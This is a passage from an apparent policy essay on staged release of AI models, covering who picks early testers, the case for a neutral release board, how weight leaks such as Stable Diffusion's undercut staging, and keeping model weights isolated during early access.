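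Developers can reply that they have to choose somebody and can widen access over time. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Publishing the selection criteria also helps, but the company still makes the decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" pick the early users. This would bring in a wider range of uses and give testers less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. That fear makes a staged release less useful, because problems are less likely to be found when testers keep quiet about them.

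A leak can also defeat the purpose of a staged release. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before its planned release of the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). If an early leak would make all the harm unavoidable, a 30% chance of one cuts the benefit of staging in the invented case from 10 units to 7, and a 50% chance cuts it to 5, which leaves no net gain.

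Developers should let early users work with the model without giving them a copy. OpenAI gave some GPT-2 partners only a secure interface to the larger versions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of the saved weights among the protections for Astra. A small company that can't protect its weights this well should keep the early stages short, share the model with fewer people, and have its warning to software makers ready before the first customer gets access.
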